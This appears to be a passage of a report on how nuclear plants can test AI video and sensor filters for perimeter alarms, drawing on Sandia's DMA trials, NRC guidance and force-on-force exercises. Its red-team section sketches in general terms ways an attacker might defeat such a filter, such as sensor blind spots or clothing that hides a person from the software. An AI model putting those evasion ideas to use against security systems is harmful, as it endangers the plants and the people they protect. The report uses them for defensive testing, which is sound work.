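The average review time doesn't show how many decisions come too late. If reviews take 50 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, about a quarter will take more than 60. Ashmere should therefore count the late decisions. It should also start the clock when the sensor reacts, because a program that analyses ten seconds of video before it labels an alarm has already used a sixth of the 60 seconds available.

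### How many trials are enough?

If a system detected exactly 90% of intruders, it would have about a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row. A tester who sees 29 detections without a miss can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%. Higher rates take many more trials, and a single miss raises the number sharply:

| Detection rate to show with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
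|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Testers can look up such figures in Sandia National Laboratories' *Tables for Trials and Failures with PD for Designated Confidence Level* (2014). They have to choose the number of trials in advance, because the stated confidence no longer holds if they keep adding trials until the result looks good.

The NRC's guidance for fence sensors sets the 90% standard. As Horowitz describes it, one option is to test each zone weekly and run at least 30 performance tests every six months, with no failures. Another is to run one performance test a week and accept 50 successes out of 52. By the same arithmetic, 50 out of 52 supports a rate of only about 88%, but the tests cover a full year of weather. Under both options, testers are supposed to target the most vulnerable part of each stretch of fence.

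False alarms need a separate test, and it has to run long enough to measure how often they occur. The NRC's guidance allows each zone one alarm a day from a known harmless cause, such as an animal, and one from an unknown cause. NIST explains how to plan such a test for radiation detectors, and the same statistics apply to fence alarms. If alarms occurred randomly at an average of one a day, there would be a 5% chance of none in three days. Three days without an alarm is therefore the shortest test that can show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one a day, but it would provide little evidence about the rate during a storm.

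### What Sandia's trials found

Some of the most detailed public results concern Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), which Sandia developed with the company Management Sciences. DMA combines signals from sensors such as radar and video and raises an alarm only when something moves as if deliberately approaching the site. It does much the same job as Ashmere's filter.

The table draws on *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)* (Russell, 2023) and *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors* (Russell, 2026). "Passed" means DMA exceeded the Department of Energy's detection requirements for a site with two fences.

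| Place | Detection of test intruders | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional perimeter with two fences, 2015 | Passed | One in six months |
| Desert ground outside a fence | Passed, with 35 out of 35 for each of four ways of moving | None in 28 hours |
| Cook nuclear plant, on Lake Michigan, 2022 | Passed, except for runners | None from weather or waves in 61 hours, but too many from wildlife |
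| Waterford nuclear plant, in the rainy season, 2022 | Passed where the radar had a clear view | None from rain and fewer than one a day from birds in 15 days |

These results are encouraging, though they come from the laboratory that helped to develop the product. The desert trial shows a detection rate of at least 92% for each way of moving. Its 28 hours without a false alarm are weaker evidence, because they are compatible with a true rate of about 2.6 false alarms a day. The six-month trial provides much stronger evidence on false alarms. The number of alarms DMA filtered out is less clear, because Russell's 2023 slides give the same figure, more than 150,000, for six months at one site and 28 hours at another.

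Tests at the two power plants revealed problems that the desert tests had not. At Cook, DMA needed a faster sensor to detect people running, and animals on the shore caused too many alarms. A plant should therefore repeat a supplier's tests at its own site, preferably in the season with the worst conditions.

These trials cover sensing and false alarms, but not whether operators made better decisions or guards arrived sooner, so they don't measure the effectiveness of a whole site. This matters because Sandia also proposes DMA as part of a design for new reactors that would have one fence instead of two, and estimates that it would cost 40% less than a traditional perimeter. Horowitz notes that a US plant that removed the usual fences and cleared zone would need exemptions from NRC rules. He also asks how guards would know the direction of an attack if someone disabled a sensor that the whole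 design relied on. A fair test would compare the new design with the traditional two-fence perimeter.

### Attackers who adapt

Suppose two metres of a 100-metre stretch of Ashmere's fence lie in a dip that the sensors can't see. Testers who cross at random places will go undetected 2% of the time, so there is a 55% chance that the sensors will detect all 30 crossings in a test. The fence would probably pass, but an attacker who knew about the dip could cross undetected every time.

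More random trials would eventually expose the dip, but a 98% detection rate would still be misleading because it applies to intruders who choose their route at random. A skilled attacker looks for the other 2%, and may find a weakness that ordinary trials don't include, such as clothing that hides a person from the software.

A red team is a group that plays the attacker in order to find such weaknesses. The NRC asked for this kind of test when Sandia presented DMA's results in July 2024. Russell (2025), in *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm*, describes how it would work:

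- Testers first check that the sensors and software work normally, using walkers, runners and a metal ball that imitates a crawling person on radar.
- Sandia's security specialists and DMA's developers learn how every part works, think of ways to defeat it and try them.
- Outsiders then do the same. The plan calls NRC specialists essential and invites teams from the Department of Energy, the military and other laboratories.
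- For each success, analysts work out whether a sensor or the algorithm was at fault.

Telling the attackers how the system works is a strength of the plan, because a real attacker may have studied the product or recruited an insider. Inviting outsiders also helps, since developers tend to think of the attacks they designed the system to stop. But the plan covers only physical attacks. DMA's code was still a development version, and Russell considered it unready for a test against hackers.

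Secrecy could make any weaknesses harder to fix. A list of which tests succeeded or failed would be unclassified, but a description of what the testers did might not be. The programmers at Management Sciences have no security clearance, and Sandia had yet to work out how they could repair a flaw they weren't allowed to know about. Outsiders may learn little from the results, because any vulnerabilities are expected to be classified, according to the plan. Russell's 2026 slides gave June of that year as the completion date.

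If a red team succeeds in three of 20 attempts, Ashmere can't conclude that attackers will succeed 15% of the time, because a real attacker would repeat whichever method worked. If all 20 attempts fail, Ashmere can conclude only that this team didn't find a way through in the time it had.

### Mock attacks on the whole site

Force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack force takes on a plant's guards, test the entire security response, from the first alarm to the final fight. They can reveal failures that tests of individual parts miss, such as an operator recognising an intruder but sending the guards to the wrong gate.

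Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, reports that mock attackers achieved their goal at 27 of the 57 US plants the NRC had tested by 1998, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. He puts the failure rate today at about 5% to 10% of plants a year. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear security.

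Exercises are too rare to measure a small improvement. To show reliably that Ashmere's filter raises effectiveness from 68% to 80%, the plant would need roughly 200 mock attacks with the filter and another 200 without it. US law has required an NRC-run exercise every three years. It is more practical to measure sensing, assessment and response times separately in many small tests, combine the results using the formula, and use the occasional full exercise to look for mistakes in the resulting estimate.

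For example, an exercise could take place on a windy night with the filter running, and include a moment when the filter fails. The mock attackers should know that the plant uses AI and be free to exploit it. If the plant's managers choose a calm night and an easy route, the exercise will be a poor test of the filter.

The results of an exercise can therefore depend on who runs it. According to Lyman, the NRC decided in April 2026 to replace its own exercises by 2028 with ones that plants run while NRC inspectors observe. He argues that this gives owners too many chances to bias the exercise in their favour. Plant staff may know their site best, but a manager who has just bought an AI system has a reason to want it to pass. Ashmere could reduce that problem by letting an outside team choose when and how to attack.

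### Testing software that looks for insiders

A trial at the University of Texas at Austin shows why the comparison without AI is necessary. Abbott, Williams and Charlton (2020), in *Preliminary Results From Invoking Artificial Neural Networks To Measure Insider Threat Mitigation*, installed a duplicate of a research reactor's access control server, with added software that learns people's routines. They found clear patterns in 90 days of data, which included 13,653 access records. For instance, the first person to enter the building was one of the same two people on all but one normal working day.

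The researchers then staged several attempts to enter restricted areas. The system stopped everyone who tried to enter without an authorized badge, but an ordinary badge reader should do that too, so this doesn't show that the AI added anything. The system also stopped most people who entered the building with their own badge and then used a colleague's at an inner door. It let in everyone who used a colleague's badge from the start.

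The second result is the most promising, because a conventional system might accept the borrowed badge. But the slides give no figure more precise than "most cases" and no false alarm rate. A better test would run the same attempts through the old system, then count how many attempts only the new system caught and how many innocent people the new system stopped.

### What makes a model credible?

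*Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) distinguishes trust, trustworthiness and credibility, which people often confuse. Trust describes the person who relies on a model. Trustworthiness describes the model, including whether its biases are known and its results can be explained. Credibility is the technical evidence for the model, such as tests against reality and estimates of uncertainty. An operator may trust a model that lacks this evidence.

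Acquesta starts from a scale that Sandia developed for computer simulations, with levels from 0 to 3. As in the three regulators' ratings, the required level rises with the consequences of a decision and with how much the decision depends on the model. For uncertainty, expert judgement alone is enough at level 0, while level 3 requires a comprehensive analysis and independent review.

A measure of uncertainty isn't enough by itself because, as Acquesta points out, it can't show whether the model is solving the right problem. Ashmere's program might give a 97% probability that an alarm is an animal because nobody included crawling people in its training data. The scale also doesn't fully fit AI, because engineers can check whether a simulation solves its equations correctly, but a learned model doesn't start with equations. Acquesta's examples come from scientific modelling, so a plant would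 still have to work out what counts as good evidence for a camera.

### Shared and virtual testbeds

Few plants can afford all this testing alone. The laboratory experts surveyed by Baweja and colleagues wanted the Office of International Nuclear Security to develop test methods that partner countries could use themselves. One expert had already led such trials of commercial video products, and another suggested comparing AI with people to find out where it helps and where it hinders. The experts did not want the office to certify products. One said the office should do some testing, but "not in a way that produces a matrix of acceptable or unacceptable things."

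The paper also proposes a shared testbed where specialists could run standard tests of cameras, video analytics and access control. Foreign partners, reactor developers and regulators could all use it. Standard tests would make products easier to compare, but the trials at Cook suggest that products that do well at the testbed would still need testing at each site. The testbed's records would need strong protection, since they could reveal weaknesses in products that many plants use.

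Some proposed measures of success, such as fewer staff hours, shorter investigations and lower training costs, need care. A filter that dismissed every alarm would greatly reduce staff hours and investigation times. Ashmere should count such savings only after showing that the filter doesn't let more intruders through.

Virtual testbeds make experiments cheaper and safer. *iFAN Ecosystem* (Do, Meece and colleagues, 2026) connects a three-dimensional model of a nuclear plant to a reactor simulator, so that researchers can try out AI, robots, cyberattacks and physical security before moving to a real site. This is useful for finding obvious faults and rehearsing attacks that would be dangerous to stage. It can't replace real trials, since neural networks have done much worse on a real sodium loop than on simulated data.

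### From a silent trial to daily use

In a silent trial, the AI receives live data and makes decisions, but operators don't see the decisions and nothing depends on them. Ashmere could run its filter this way for three months while operators assess alarms as before. Staff would stage two climbs a night at varied places. That would give about 180 tests, enough to show a pass rate of at least 98% if the filter missed none. The trial could also show whether the filter's false alarms would fit the plant's alarm budget.

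A silent trial can't show how the filter would affect operators, since they never see its labels. In the next stage, operators would see the labels but still receive every alarm. Ashmere could choose at random which nights the labels appear, then compare how many staged climbs operators recognise, and how quickly, with and without them. If the nights weren't chosen at random, the filter might look good only because the nights with labels were calmer.

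If the results are good, the plant could let the filter dismiss alarms on one stretch of fence, and only when operators can't keep up. The plant should decide beforehand what would make it go back a stage, such as the filter dismissing even one alarm caused by someone climbing the fence, or more than one decision in 20 coming late. It has to keep the old system ready throughout, because it can't easily go back once that system has been removed.

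Operators will know a trial is under way and may be unusually attentive for the first few weeks. Ashmere should keep staging unannounced climbs after the trial ends.

### Testing again after every change

A software update can invalidate this evidence. Russell's plan for DMA requires testers to repeat the basic detection and false alarm tests after any change to the software, in case fixing one weakness creates another. The NRC's guidance likewise calls for performance tests after repairs or outages, but the NRC wrote it for older sensors. NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* calls the guidance technically out of date and says it doesn't cover new technologies that need different tests. A draft revision, NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), lists timely assessment and the integration of the whole system among the factors that determine effectiveness. In April 2026, Horowitz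 still described the revision as forthcoming.

Frequent updates make full retesting impractical. If Ashmere's supplier releases a new version every month and a full trial takes three months, the plant will never finish testing one version before the next arrives. It could accept only two regular updates a year and use a shorter test for urgent security repairs.

For the shorter test, the plant could run its private recordings of staged climbs through both the old and new versions of the filter. Comparing the results would show any climber that the old version caught and the new one missed. Recordings don't test the cameras or the connections, so staff would also need to stage about 30 live climbs.

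A new kind of attack can make old test results obsolete even if the software hasn't changed. Sandia National Laboratories' *The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign Whitepaper* (2024) describes a seven-year, $45 million research programme that aims to reassess a system within two weeks of a surprise such as a new threat or a failed test. The programme covers ordinary faults and attackers with a government's resources and an insider's help. It studies the controllers inside equipment rather than AI cameras, and it has yet to show that it can meet the two-week target.

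Ashmere would need a plan for those two weeks. If someone published a pattern that hid people from its filter, the plant could stop the filter from dismissing alarms the same day, call in extra operators and ask a red team to try the pattern at the fence.
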